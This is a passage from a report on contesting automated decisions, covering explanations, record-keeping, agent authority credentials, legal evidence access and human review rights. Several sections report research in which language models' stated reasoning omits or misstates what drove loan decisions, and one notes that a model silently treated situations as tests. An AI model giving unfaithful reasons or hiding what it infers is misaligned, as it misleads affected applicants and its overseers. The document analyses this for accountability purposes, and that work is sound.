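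Freiesleben and colleagues say this can justify reversing the decision, which seems too strong. The 30% applies to a model picked before anyone knows its answer. The applicant already knows that the model used in her case refused her, and if refusal is correct, that model was right. Because a 70 to 30 split shows that her result depended partly on chance, it is a good reason for a person to look at her file, but it does not show that she should get the loan.

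Ignored evidence is information the model never had. A professor who accuses a student of cheating can look at the student's early drafts and change her mind, but a cheating detector uses only the inputs its designers chose. Similarly, a rejected loan applicant might have just signed a permanent employment contract that the application form had no box for. If the lender would have approved her had it known about the contract, the refusal was wrong, even though it was correct based on the information the model had.

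The applicant has to argue that a permanent contract raises her chance of repaying from 0.78 to above 0.80, but neither side can calculate this because the lender usually has no model that includes the new fact. Freiesleben and colleagues expect the two sides to negotiate, and they think lenders should be most willing to listen when the model is weak or the case is uncertain.

### Grounds for a review and grounds for reversal

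In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) define contestability as giving people information they can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information need only show a serious possibility of error, enough to start a review, rather than prove that the decision was wrong. They call this a *triggering standard*, as opposed to an *overturn standard*.

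By that standard, a single counterfactual can be enough, such as one showing that a rejected job applicant would have got an interview had she been white. It counts even if a smaller change would also have got her the interview. Freiesleben and colleagues leave discrimination aside because other researchers already study it closely. The two papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest, since one is mainly about what should reverse a decision and the other about what should reopen it.

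Both doubt that the usual single counterfactual does much to help people discover wrong data. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has miscalculated her ratio of debt to income. If the explanation happens to mention that ratio, she can calculate it herself and find the mistake. If it mentions her savings instead, she learns nothing about the error. The loan applicant is lucky in the same way, because someone who earns €2,700 will notice that something is wrong when told that €2,300 would have sufficed. Showing people their records lets them find such errors whichever factor the explanation mentions.

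Huang and Grote also expect the two sides to be opponents. Many counterfactuals are true of the same refusal, and a company can choose one that does not embarrass it. A rejected applicant might be told, truthfully but uselessly, that a PhD would have got him the job. Requiring the company to disclose every suspicious counterfactual would take a lot of testing, because factors can matter in combination. A model might reject someone it would have accepted as a white man, but not as a white woman or a Black man. Three sensitive characteristics produce seven combinations to test, and ten produce 1,023.

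Their solution is to let people question the model themselves, with help from a case worker who knows which questions are worth asking. Freiesleben and colleagues propose similar access. The number of questions has to be limited, because enough answers could let someone copy the model or infer private information from it.

Huang and Grote's example of Yaojun shows how a counterfactual can lead to better evidence. A hospital's model predicts that he is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that the prediction would have been different if he were not vegan. Vegans often get too little iron, but Yaojun has too much because of thalassaemia, a blood disorder. He can use the counterfactual to work out which fact to bring to the hospital, provided that he or someone helping him understands the connection, although it does not show that the prediction is wrong. A lender could help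 applicants in the same way by putting the counterfactual next to the recorded income in its letter and asking them to check that the income is right.

### When a language model writes the reasons

All these methods assume that people can rerun the model and that a separate program calculates the explanation. A language model can produce both the decision and the reasons. It generates text piece by piece, each piece depending on the text so far. If a lender asks it to assess an application, it may write out its reasoning before the decision, an explanation afterwards, or both.

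An explanation written after a decision cannot have caused it. Reasoning written beforehand can influence the decision, but so can details of the application that the reasoning may not mention. Developers mostly train models to give correct answers and text that people find useful, and a model can do both without describing its own workings accurately.

Researchers have known since at least 2023 that a language model's explanation can leave out something that influenced its answer. That year, Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always (A). The models then leaned towards (A) on new questions, but their written explanations did not mention the pattern.

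*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test much closer to the decisions at issue here. Seven language models from 2025 decided on 2,500 invented loan applications, 1,336 job applications and 1,500 invented university applications. Another language model suggested details that might affect the result and, for each detail, wrote two versions of each application intended to differ only in that detail. The researchers then compared approval rates and checked whether the models cited the detail as a justification in their written reasoning. They classed a detail as a hidden influence if it shifted approvals significantly but the models cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

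The hidden influences shifted approvals by between 1.5 and 6 percentage points. In the loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 points more often, and its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when it refused one applicant, and as outweighed by good creditworthiness when it approved the other. Gemma 3 27B approved applicants who seemed proficient in English 4.8 points more often. All the hidden effects of gender and race favoured women and minorities.

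An applicant who received the refusal in that pair would have tried to pay off her debts. She could not have learned from it that her application differed from a successful one only by a sentence about religion.

Each model assessed each version only once, and a model's answers can vary between runs, so some decisions may have changed by chance. The experiment shows that religion affected approvals overall, but not which applicants it affected. The experiment was designed to find unmentioned influences, so it does not measure how often reasoning is unfaithful in general. The other six models discussed religion too often in the loan test for it to count as hidden.

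A model can mention a detail without admitting that it influenced the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up one race-related detail in 67.5% of ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In the loan test, Grok sometimes called an applicant's background "irrelevant to financial underwriting" in its reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues counted such dismissals as mentions, so a model could pass by denying a real influence.

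Reasoning that looks unbiased is weak evidence that the decision was unbiased. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five language models and found that bias in the reasoning was not closely related to bias in the answer. The correlation was below 0.6 in most cases, where 1 would mean that the two always rose and fell together.

Sometimes the influence is the way a person writes, rather than a fact she could correct. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, studied how signs of identity in people's writing affect models' answers about subjects including government benefits and pay. The models recommended lower salaries for non-White job applicants than for White ones. The study did not test explanations, but its result suggests that a claimant could find every entry in her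 file correct and still be disadvantaged by how she wrote her letter.

Stated reasons can also be false. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked small open models questions about films and people, and gave them a short profile of each possible answer. The models had to choose an answer and name something missing from the profile of one they had rejected. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile contained the fact that the model said was missing.

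Rastogi then tested complaints that were true by adding the missing fact to the profile and asking again. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B had complained that a rejected film's profile did not mention the director's death. The model switched to that film when Rastogi added a sentence about the death, but not when the profile was given an irrelevant sentence of similar length. In one set of tests, adding the missing fact worked better than adding an irrelevant sentence, but Rastogi could not confirm this with a second group of models. The clearest finding was that an irrelevant sentence changed more choices when added to the profile the model had complained about than when added to another one.

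Film trivia differs greatly from food assistance, and larger models may do better. Still, the 32% figure is a reason for a simple precaution. If a language model drafts a letter refusing benefits because "your file contains no recent payslip", the office can use ordinary software to check the file for a recent payslip before sending the letter.

### Reading reasons from a model's internal activity

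If the written reasoning is unreliable, one alternative is to examine the calculations that produced it. While a language model runs, its internal state consists of long lists of numbers called *activations*. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, built at the AI company Anthropic, that turns these numbers into sentences. The tool uses two copies of a language model, trained together. One turns a set of activations into a description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. A more accurate reconstruction means that the description carried more information about the activations.

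The tool revealed things that models left out of their text. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool picked up signs that the model was treating some situations as tests without saying so. It also showed that models infer details about users from context, such as their gender or occupation. Such a tool might one day show that a lender's model had guessed an applicant's religion from her name.

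That would still not prove that religion affected the decision, because a model can register a fact without using it. To find out, the lender would have to change the religion in the application and run it again, as Arcuschin and colleagues did. The training also rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods.

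Other tools are at an earlier stage. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a better way to identify the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations, but ask readers to treat the result like preliminary work shared at a lab meeting.

Written reasoning may be becoming less informative, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team gave this as one reason for moving away from trying to understand models completely and towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that translate their internal activity into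 text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

A tool that reads a model's activations must be more reliable to give reasons to an affected person than to monitor the model. An engineer can investigate a false alarm and dismiss it, but a claimant who is given a false reason may spend her 90-day appeal period arguing about the wrong thing. Most welfare offices and lenders could not use these tools anyway, because they use language models through a provider's service and have no access to the activations. For now, internal readings are better suited to helping auditors decide what to test than to explaining a decision in a letter.

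### Whether people give truer reasons

Psychologists have good evidence that people, too, can make biased decisions without biased thoughts, although Rajwal and colleagues remark in passing that language models differ from human beings in this respect. In 1977 Nisbett and Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. In 2005 Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, and often explained a choice they had not made.

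Employers' decisions show a similar pattern. In the early 2000s, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 invented CVs to American employers. CVs with White-sounding names got a callback 9.65% of the time, and equivalent ones with Black-sounding names 6.45%. Few of those employers would have given an applicant's name as the reason for rejection. The gap of 3.2 percentage points is about as large as many of those that Arcuschin and colleagues found, though in the opposite direction.

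None of these experiments tested officials writing formal reasons. An official who has to cite a rule and the evidence for it may give more accurate reasons than a shopper, or may just write a more professional rationalisation. Assuming that human reasons are faithful would be rash, as would estimating how often they are not.

Huang and Grote discuss the complaint that a right to explanation holds software to a double standard. The complaint is persuasive about what a letter to a claimant should contain. A false reason misleads the claimant equally whether a person or a program wrote it.

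But we can reasonably expect more testing of an AI system, because more testing is possible. A caseworker can't decide the same application afresh with only the claimant's religion changed, because she will remember the first version. A lender can run this test on a model thousands of times before using it to refuse any real customer. A hidden influence in a widely used model also affects more people than a caseworker's prejudice, which affects only her own cases. If a model decides 200,000 applications a year, a shift of 3.7 percentage points changes the outcome of about 7,400 of them.

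An office that uses a language model can also reduce what it has to explain. The model could extract the claimant's income from the payslips, and a fixed formula could then compare it with the income limit. The model might still misread a payslip, but the letter would state the figure the model extracted, and the claimant would know whether it was right.

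## Records and evidence that make review possible

The welfare office can tell the claimant which income figure its software used only if the office saved that figure at the time. Suppose she appeals the refusal and a hearing officer reaches her case four months later. By then the state wage database lists the warehouse wages under the right woman, the software company has raised the match threshold from 0.85 to 0.95, and the caseworker has dealt with about 25,000 other files. When the hearing officer runs the application through the software again, it recommends approval.

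The officer can restore the claimant's food assistance, but nobody can say why the office refused it, so any reason the office gives now will be a guess. The officer also cannot tell whether the office owes the claimant back payments, or whether the old threshold cut off other households. The Colorado and Texas benefits systems that Citron described left officials in this position because they kept no audit trail. OpenAI, by contrast, could find the Medicare breach in the records of its agents' past runs, although that took 54 days.

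### What the record must hold

For the refused application, a usable record would have seven parts.

| Part of the record | Example | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Authority and its limits | The software may compare wages and recommend a refusal, but a caseworker must decide | Whether the office had power to act this way |
| System version | Version 4.2, match threshold 0.85 | Whether a rerun gives the same result |
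| Inputs | The application and both wage records, as they stood that day | Whether the data were right |
| Outputs | Match score 0.9, income $3,250, "refuse" | Whether the letter gave the true reason |
| Actions taken | Closed the file and ended payments | What needs undoing |
| Human interventions | Caseworker opened the file at 10:14:05 and approved the refusal at 10:15:41 | Whether anyone considered the case |
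| Messages sent | The refusal letter and the address it went to | Whether the claimant received notice |

If a language model makes the recommendation, the office should also save the full instructions it gave the model and the model's full response. The model may answer differently next time, so the saved text may be the only evidence of what it produced. For an AI agent, the record has to include small steps, because a reminder sent to an old address can end someone's payments without any decision to refuse them. Ordinary software outside the agent should write this record, since the agent's own account can be false.

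### Recording the whole process

If an AI system uses a threshold of 0.85 to decide whether to refuse a request, a log of the refusal would not show who chose that threshold, or why. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, therefore treat an automated decision as a process that starts when an organisation first considers using a system and continues after the outcome. They take the idea from English administrative law, in which courts mostly examine how an official reached a decision rather than whether it was the right one.

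The framework has four stages. In *commissioning*, the organisation records what the system is for, what it will replace, what risks it assessed and what it agreed with suppliers. A supplier may refuse to hand over information unless the contract requires it. Cobbe and colleagues cite an Australian who could not find out how a system calculated rental subsidies because a third party owned the software.

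*Model building* covers where the data came from, how developers filled gaps in it, which approaches they tried and dropped, and how they tested the result. The choice of test is also worth recording. If the developers picked a match threshold of 0.85 because it caught 99% of undeclared wages, but never counted how many innocent people it matched to strangers, a reviewer should be able to see that.

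In the *decision-making* stage, the organisation logs each case's inputs and outputs, what the screen showed the caseworker, and what followed. Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happens, because daily practice often departs from the manual. For example, the welfare office's manual might require caseworkers to phone the employer whenever two addresses differ, but the log could show that a caseworker approved such a case in 96 seconds without calling.

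*Investigation* covers audits, their findings and any repairs, along with disclosures: what the organisation released, to whom and when.

A record of everything would be too long to review. An agent that takes 5,000 actions a day and writes 50 kilobytes about each produces about 91 gigabytes a year, which is cheap to store but more than any hearing officer can read. Cobbe and colleagues want information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will examine it. This is sensible, but it largely lets the organisation under examination decide what to record, and that organisation may benefit from treating very little as relevant. A statutory minimum along the lines of the seven parts above would limit that discretion.

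### Credentials that show an agent's authority

The first part of the record, the grant of authority, is the hardest to check when an AI agent deals with strangers. A hotel that receives a booking from an agent cannot see the instruction behind it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the agent carry proof of its authority, built on the technology that already lets people sign in to one website with an account from another.

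The proposal uses three digital documents, called tokens. The first identifies the user. The second identifies the agent and may describe its abilities and limitations. The third, the *delegation token*, refers to the other two and states what the agent may do, when that permission expires, and how to check whether the user has withdrawn it. The user signs the delegation token digitally, so anyone can verify who issued it and that nobody has altered it since.

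Stating the limits precisely is harder than signing them, because ordinary software cannot enforce an instruction such as "Book something reasonable." South and colleagues would have a language model turn the user's words into precise permissions, such as which files the agent may open, and have the user approve the result. They admit that users may miss translation errors, and that people who see too many requests start approving them without reading them. The scheme could also reduce privacy, because the company that verifies the tokens could track which services a person's agents visit.

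Payment companies have since taken up the idea. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry association that sets sign-in standards, announced it would develop payment specifications from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. According to the FIDO Alliance, Verifiable Intent joins the consumer's verified identity, the instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction in one tamper-resistant record. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for payment cards, is working on a way for businesses involved in a card payment to see what the consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

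Most of this is still being drafted. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) found no complete public deployment of AP2 to study for *Beyond the Mandate* and had to build their own. In September 2026, the FIDO Alliance's chief executive wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* that how to confirm who was behind an agent's transaction remained unresolved.

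### One hotel booking through several agents

Suppose an office manager tells her company's AI agent to book a refundable room in Lyon for at most €450, then leaves for the day. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the booking would go roughly like this:

1. The agent writes her limits into two *open mandates*, one for the purchase and one for the payment. She approves them on a screen that no language model controls. The signed mandates name this agent's key, so another agent cannot use them.
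2. The hotel's agent offers a room for €440, and the hotel signs the offer.
3. The company's agent checks the offer against the limits and signs two *closed mandates*, each tied to that exact offer.
4. The firm that holds the company's card details checks the payment mandate and releases a payment credential for this booking.
5. The hotel checks the purchase mandate, its payment processor takes the money, and both issue signed receipts.

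If a dispute follows, the mandates and receipts together show what the manager approved and what the hotel sold.

The chain can fail at the first step if the agent writes "at most €450" but leaves out "refundable", and the manager doesn't notice. Every later check would succeed, and the company would have booked a room it cannot cancel. Aviv and colleagues conclude that valid signatures alone do not ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted. Settling this dispute would require the manager's original message, so the record should keep it as well as the mandate.

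The next weak point appears if the company's agent passes the job to a travel agency's agent, which passes it to a booking site's agent. The current version of AP2 doesn't cover delegation between shopping agents. According to *AIP* (2026), a proposal for verifying such delegation, ordinary signed tokens don't solve the problem because their holder can't change them after signing. An agent with permission to spend €450 anywhere in Lyon would have to issue a new token to pass on permission to spend only €440 at one hotel, and the new token breaks the link to the manager. South and colleagues suggest that the receiving agent reply with its own precise statement of the limits, which the first agent or the user would approve and log. The manager would then have another chance to notice that "refundable" had been left out.

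Authority can also end before the signature expires. If the company dismisses the manager at noon and the agent books at two, the hotel may still see a valid mandate. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) propose checking current authority just before each payment and issuing a permission that works once. They work for ChainIT, which sells such a system, but the problem is real.

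The hotel and the company's agent may hold the purchase records, while the payment firms may hold others. AP2 does not specify how long anyone must keep these records or how to retrieve them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that AP2 also has no built-in way to take money back, so the company would have to pursue a refund by other means.

All of this mainly protects the parties to a payment. A benefits claimant has no mandate to present and may never deal with the agent that affects her. But a welfare office could use the same technology internally, giving its agent a credential that lets it flag mismatched wages but not stop payments. If a payment stopped without a caseworker's approval, a reviewer could see, without examining the agent's reasoning, that the agent had exceeded its authority.

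### Stewart's study of 168 legal cases

A good record helps the claimant only if she or someone acting for her can see it. Stewart's *Beyond Explanation* (2026) collects 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, in areas including work, credit, housing and government benefits. He searched legal databases, regulators' enforcement actions, academic surveys and journalism. Each case had to involve an algorithm that played a material role in a harmful decision, a formal challenge, and either an outcome or enough history to classify.

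Stewart classed access to evidence as full if the challengers obtained the inputs, the outputs and either the system's logic or comparable cases. It was partial if they saw outputs or could infer patterns. Stewart counted a challenge as successful if it led to a settlement of at least $50,000, a favourable judgment, a court order or a regulator's formal finding.

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Ongoing |
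|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 resolved cases where they had some access to evidence (93%), and in 1 of the 11 where they had none (9%). The one success without access was a challenge to California's unemployment agency, which reversed mass account lockouts after a public outcry. The quality of the organisation's explanation made little difference. Challengers with access won 94% of cases after a detailed explanation and 94% after none, while the four who had a detailed explanation but no evidence all lost. Stewart's comparison of explanations, however, counts 13 resolved cases without access instead of 11.

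He did all the coding alone. When he recoded 50 cases two weeks later, he reached the same answer on access in 47 of them, which shows that he was consistent but not that anyone else would agree. In borderline cases, he recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if their claims stayed general. Specific claims are more likely to win anyway, so this rule makes it harder to tell how much access itself affected the outcome.

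Stewart says that the figures cannot show that access causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, so many people without evidence never reach court. Challengers who get the evidence and find nothing may drop out before a ruling. Companies may settle to avoid damaging disclosures, whether or not they did wrong. Experienced lawyers pick strong cases, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure in cases they find convincing. A strong case may therefore lead to both access and victory.

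The way he found cases is also a problem. He took consent decrees, settlements above $50,000 and formal findings from regulators' files, and most of these count as successes by definition. Because regulators can usually compel evidence, these cases would raise the success rate for cases with access even if access had no effect.

Six of the eight failures with access were claims against online platforms. Stewart attributes them to Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for much of what users post, and concludes that evidence cannot help where the law gives no remedy. That conclusion is right, but the label "full access" is doubtful because courts generally dismissed these cases before the plaintiffs could demand internal documents. Counting the six as having no access would widen the gap in success rates to 101 of 103 with access and 1 of 17 without. That wider gap would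 not be stronger evidence that access helps, because a legal barrier defeated those claims. Arbitration clauses similarly defeated some drivers' cases against Uber and Lyft, keeping the drivers from both the evidence and a judgment.

The study is therefore weak evidence about how many more people would win if they could see their records. Fairness is a better argument for access, because someone who must prove an error should be able to look for it.

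### Five ways a challenge can fail

Stewart uses the cases to argue that laws on explanation address only the first of five obstacles:

- **Opacity:** the claimant does not know why the office refused her.
- **Explanation without evidence:** she knows it counted $1,400 in extra wages but cannot see the record they came from.
- **Evidence without a forum:** she has proof that the wages are not hers, but nobody will hear an appeal.
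- **A forum without standards:** an official hears her but may decide on any basis.
- **Standards without remedies:** she wins, and the office neither pays her nor corrects the file.

By his count, lack of evidence was the main obstacle in 126 of the 168 cases, although challengers eventually got at least some evidence in 140. He warns that court records are a poor guide to which obstacle is most common, because people who never learn why they were refused seldom sue.

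### A right to test the system

To remove the second obstacle, Stewart proposes that anyone harmed by a decision in which an algorithm played a material part should be able to change the inputs and see how the result changes. They would have 30 days to request access and could make up to 50 attempts, using the version of the system that made the decision. Each attempt would show their score, its margin of uncertainty and their ranking, but not the model's internal workings. If the organisation had not kept that version, the dispute would start with a presumption in favour of the person harmed.

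In his example, an employer's software gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42, below the 0.60 she needs. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. This gives her grounds for an appeal, though not the job itself, and the employer must then explain why the year should matter. She could also appeal if the change moved her ranking by more than 15 percentile points, even if the decision stayed the same.

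After the tutoring company iTutorGroup rejected a woman's application, she applied again with the same details but a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview. The US agency that enforces employment discrimination law sued, and the company settled for $365,000 in 2023. She could run this test because the company let her apply twice, but a welfare claimant can't do the same because they have only one identity to apply with.

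For the food-assistance claimant, a test would show that removing the warehouse wages turns the refusal into an approval, but not whose wages they were. She needs the input record for that, and it takes less work to provide. Testing is more useful when every input is accurate but the system may be using one of them unfairly, as in Maria's case.

People could use the tests to learn how to cheat. Fifty attempts are far too few to copy a complex model, but someone who halves the range each time can find a single threshold among 1,000 possible values in about ten attempts. This hardly matters for an income limit that the office publishes anyway, but it matters a great deal for a fraud detector. Stewart would therefore let only licensed representatives test fraud systems, sometimes after a delay. Organisations can cheat too, by making the test version behave better than the real one, as carmakers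 did with emissions tests. He proposes surprise inspections and logs that compare the two versions.

The limit of 50 also restricts honest users. If a model's answers vary and each version needs five runs for a reliable average, a claimant can compare her original application with only nine alternatives.

**Privacy.** The evidence that clears the claimant contains another woman's wages and address. The hearing officer needs to see both addresses, but the claimant only needs to know that they differ. If the software searches live records during tests, a claimant could type in her neighbour's name and birth year and see the neighbour's income, so the office should run tests only on the data it saved for her case. As Cobbe and colleagues warn, detailed logs can also attract interest from police and surveillance agencies, so organisations should limit who may open them and record each time someone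 does.

Testing exposes less of a company's trade secrets than handing over a formula, because the claimant sees only results. A competitor could still pool attempts from hundreds of rejected applicants, and Stewart relies on spotting suspicious patterns to prevent this. If a company has a serious objection, a court or regulator could examine the disputed material privately, as the Court of Justice required in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. These risks don't justify withholding the claimant's own inputs and outputs, which are about her and reveal little about how the model works.

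### How long to keep records

Retention rules vary widely. Colorado's new law requires companies to keep records for at least three years, as federal rules do for state food-assistance records. The EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, though the EU has postponed that duty along with the other main high-risk rules. American lenders must generally keep records of a consumer's credit application for 25 months after telling the applicant the outcome.

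Organisations should keep records for at least as long as people have to bring a challenge. The American credit rule fails this test, because an applicant has five years to sue for discrimination but the lender may lawfully destroy the file almost three years before that deadline. An even shorter period of six months leaves only about three months after a 90-day appeal period, and would not help someone who learned from a news report a year later that the software had mixed up hundreds of people. Once someone brings a challenge, the organisation should keep everything relevant until the dispute ends.

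The system version needs to be kept for as long as the case file. If the office saves the claimant's inputs for three years but its supplier deletes old versions of the software after six months, nobody can rerun her case for the remaining two and a half years. The office can prevent this only by putting the retention period in the supplier's contract when it buys the system.

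## Review by a person or body able to change the outcome

The record of a wrong refusal helps the claimant only if someone who can restore her food assistance reads it. She can usually ask the welfare office to reconsider, then appeal to an outside body such as a hearing officer or tribunal, and finally to a court. Pi and Proctor (2025), in *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, describe similar routes for AI harms in general. They warn that seeking redress takes time, money and expertise that many of the people most exposed to such harms lack.

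### From the office to the court

| Reviewer | What it can examine | Who must prove the case | Time allowed | Effect on the harm meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer, under the GDPR | Facts, law and merits | The person says what is wrong; the deployer must be able to show that it followed the GDPR | A reply within one month, or three in complex cases | No automatic suspension |
| A hearing officer for US food assistance | Facts, and how the rules apply to them | Varies by state | 60 days | Payments continue if the claimant asks in time and her approval period is still running |
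| A dispute body under the EU Digital Services Act | Whether the platform's decision was right under the law and its own terms | No fixed rule | 90 days, or 180 in complex cases | No automatic suspension |
| A court reviewing a public body | Mainly legality | Normally the person who sues | No general limit; often a year or more | Usually none unless the court orders it |

In a review of the *merits*, the reviewer considers whether the decision was right and can replace it with a better one. In a review of *legality*, the reviewer considers whether the office had power to decide, followed a fair procedure and reached a conclusion that a reasonable office could reach. A hearing officer who compares the two addresses can find that the warehouse wages are not the claimant's and order the office to pay her. A court might hold only that the office should have considered the addresses, and send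 the case back. Caputo notes that even when American courts look at the substance of an agency's decision, they often ask whether it was plausible rather than correct.

Australia lets people seek both kinds of review of many government decisions. The Digital Transformation Agency tells agencies that using AI must not narrow those rights, and that someone at the agency must be able to answer a court's or tribunal's questions about what the system did.

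For someone who lives on a benefit, whether payments continue during the review can matter more than who conducts it. Under US federal rules, if the office stops a claimant's food assistance partway through her approval period and she promptly asks for a hearing, her payments continue until the decision, though she must repay them if she loses. If the office wrongly refuses to renew her assistance, payments don't continue because the earlier approval has expired. She may wait 60 days for a decision and receive the missing money afterwards.

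In German administrative law, an objection generally suspends a burdensome decision, though there are many exceptions. Suspension can't help someone whose first application for a benefit is refused, because she has no existing payment to preserve. She needs a fast decision or a provisional payment.

### What each law requires of the reviewer

When an automated decision rests on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. The European regulators' 2018 guidance adds that the reviewer must be able to change the decision and should assess all the relevant data, including anything the person supplies. When a statute authorises the decision, as it usually would at a welfare office, that statute must provide the safeguards, so a benefits claimant's protection depends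 on how well national legislators wrote them.

Under Colorado's statute, the reviewer must be a trained person who can approve, modify or override the decision, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology*. The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence, must not default to the system's output, and must have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind it. For the claimant, the primary evidence would be her payslips and the wage records. However, the deployer has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

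*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that a business in California must either let people opt out of an automated decision or let them appeal afterwards to a human who can overturn it. The business chooses which to offer, so it can use the software on everyone and hear appeals later. It doesn't have to offer either if it uses the technology solely to assess how well someone would perform in a job or on a course, and the technology works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A rejected job applicant may therefore have no human to appeal to.

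California's SB 947 requires a human check before the decision takes effect. Governor Newsom's office announced on 30 September 2026 that he had signed the bill as part of a package of worker protections, according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the output using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files and witness interviews, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). The employer may not use output that cannot be corroborated or is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

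Checking a recommendation before a dismissal protects the worker's wages better than an appeal three months later. But a manager who sets out to corroborate the recommendation will tend to look for supporting evidence. The manager also hasn't heard from the worker, who gets a notice, a contact person and a description of the data only after the employer has decided. Outside the company, the worker can turn to the state's Labor Commissioner, who can order reinstatement.

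The EU Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, combines internal and external review. If a platform removes a post or suspends an account, the user has at least six months to complain free of charge. The platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of qualified staff, not by software alone. The user can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, at little or no cost. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees. But the body's decisions do not bind the platform, so it cannot restore a post or an account itself. If the platform ignores a decision, the user has to go to court.

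### What Colorado's draft rules leave open

Colorado's attorney general published draft rules implementing the statute in August 2026 and revised them on 6 October. Under the August version, an employer would have to acknowledge a request for review within ten days and complete the review within 45, according to the law firm Ogletree. Whenever feasible, the reviewer should be neither the original decision-maker nor that person's subordinate. According to the law firm blog Byte Back (2026), the deployer would also have to protect the reviewer from managerial pressure.

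The August draft also lists factors for deciding when review is commercially reasonable, including how serious and reversible the harm is, how large the deployer is and whether qualified reviewers are available. Review is presumed reasonable when someone suffers a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need such as housing. Under that wording, an office could argue that a missed month of food assistance is reversible because it can pay the money later. The Supreme Court took a different view of such delays in *Goldberg v. Kelly*.

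An employer could object that reviews would take too much staff time. If it rejects 239 of 240 applicants and a proper review takes 20 minutes, reviewing every rejection would take about 80 hours. But most applicants won't ask for a review, and if 12 do, the reviews would take four hours. The rules ought to judge whether the workload is reasonable by the number of requests a deployer is likely to receive, not the number of people it refuses.

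The August draft would suspend the adverse outcome during the review when possible, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. A bank can easily delay sending a debt to collectors, but a landlord who has rejected a tenant may say they can't keep a flat empty for 45 days. Somebody else may live there by the time the review ends.

Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises a comment on the October draft in which Kerry Thornhill, a master's student, raised several of these problems. She asked for protection against avoidable harm while a review is pending, reviewers with authority to change the decision, and records made at the time of what the human decision-maker considered. She also wanted reasons specific enough to dispute, such as that an employer credited the applicant with four months of relevant experience against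 a minimum of twelve, rather than that it considered "employment information". Thornhill presented the additional procedural safeguards as proposals, not as existing requirements of Colorado law.

The Colorado Attorney General (2026) draft from August illustrates her point about records. In one of its model letters, a school tells a student that "a human reviewer verified the outcome" of a scholarship decision. The student can't tell whether the reviewer read the student's bank statements or glanced at a screen. Under the same draft, a deployer that refused someone because of missing information need not accept the missing documents until the person requests human review, so people will have to request a review to submit them.

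Thornhill also separates correcting data from questioning what the deployer inferred from it. Colorado's right to correction does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. If every fact on file is accurate but the score seems unfair, human review is the only right under the act that could change the result.

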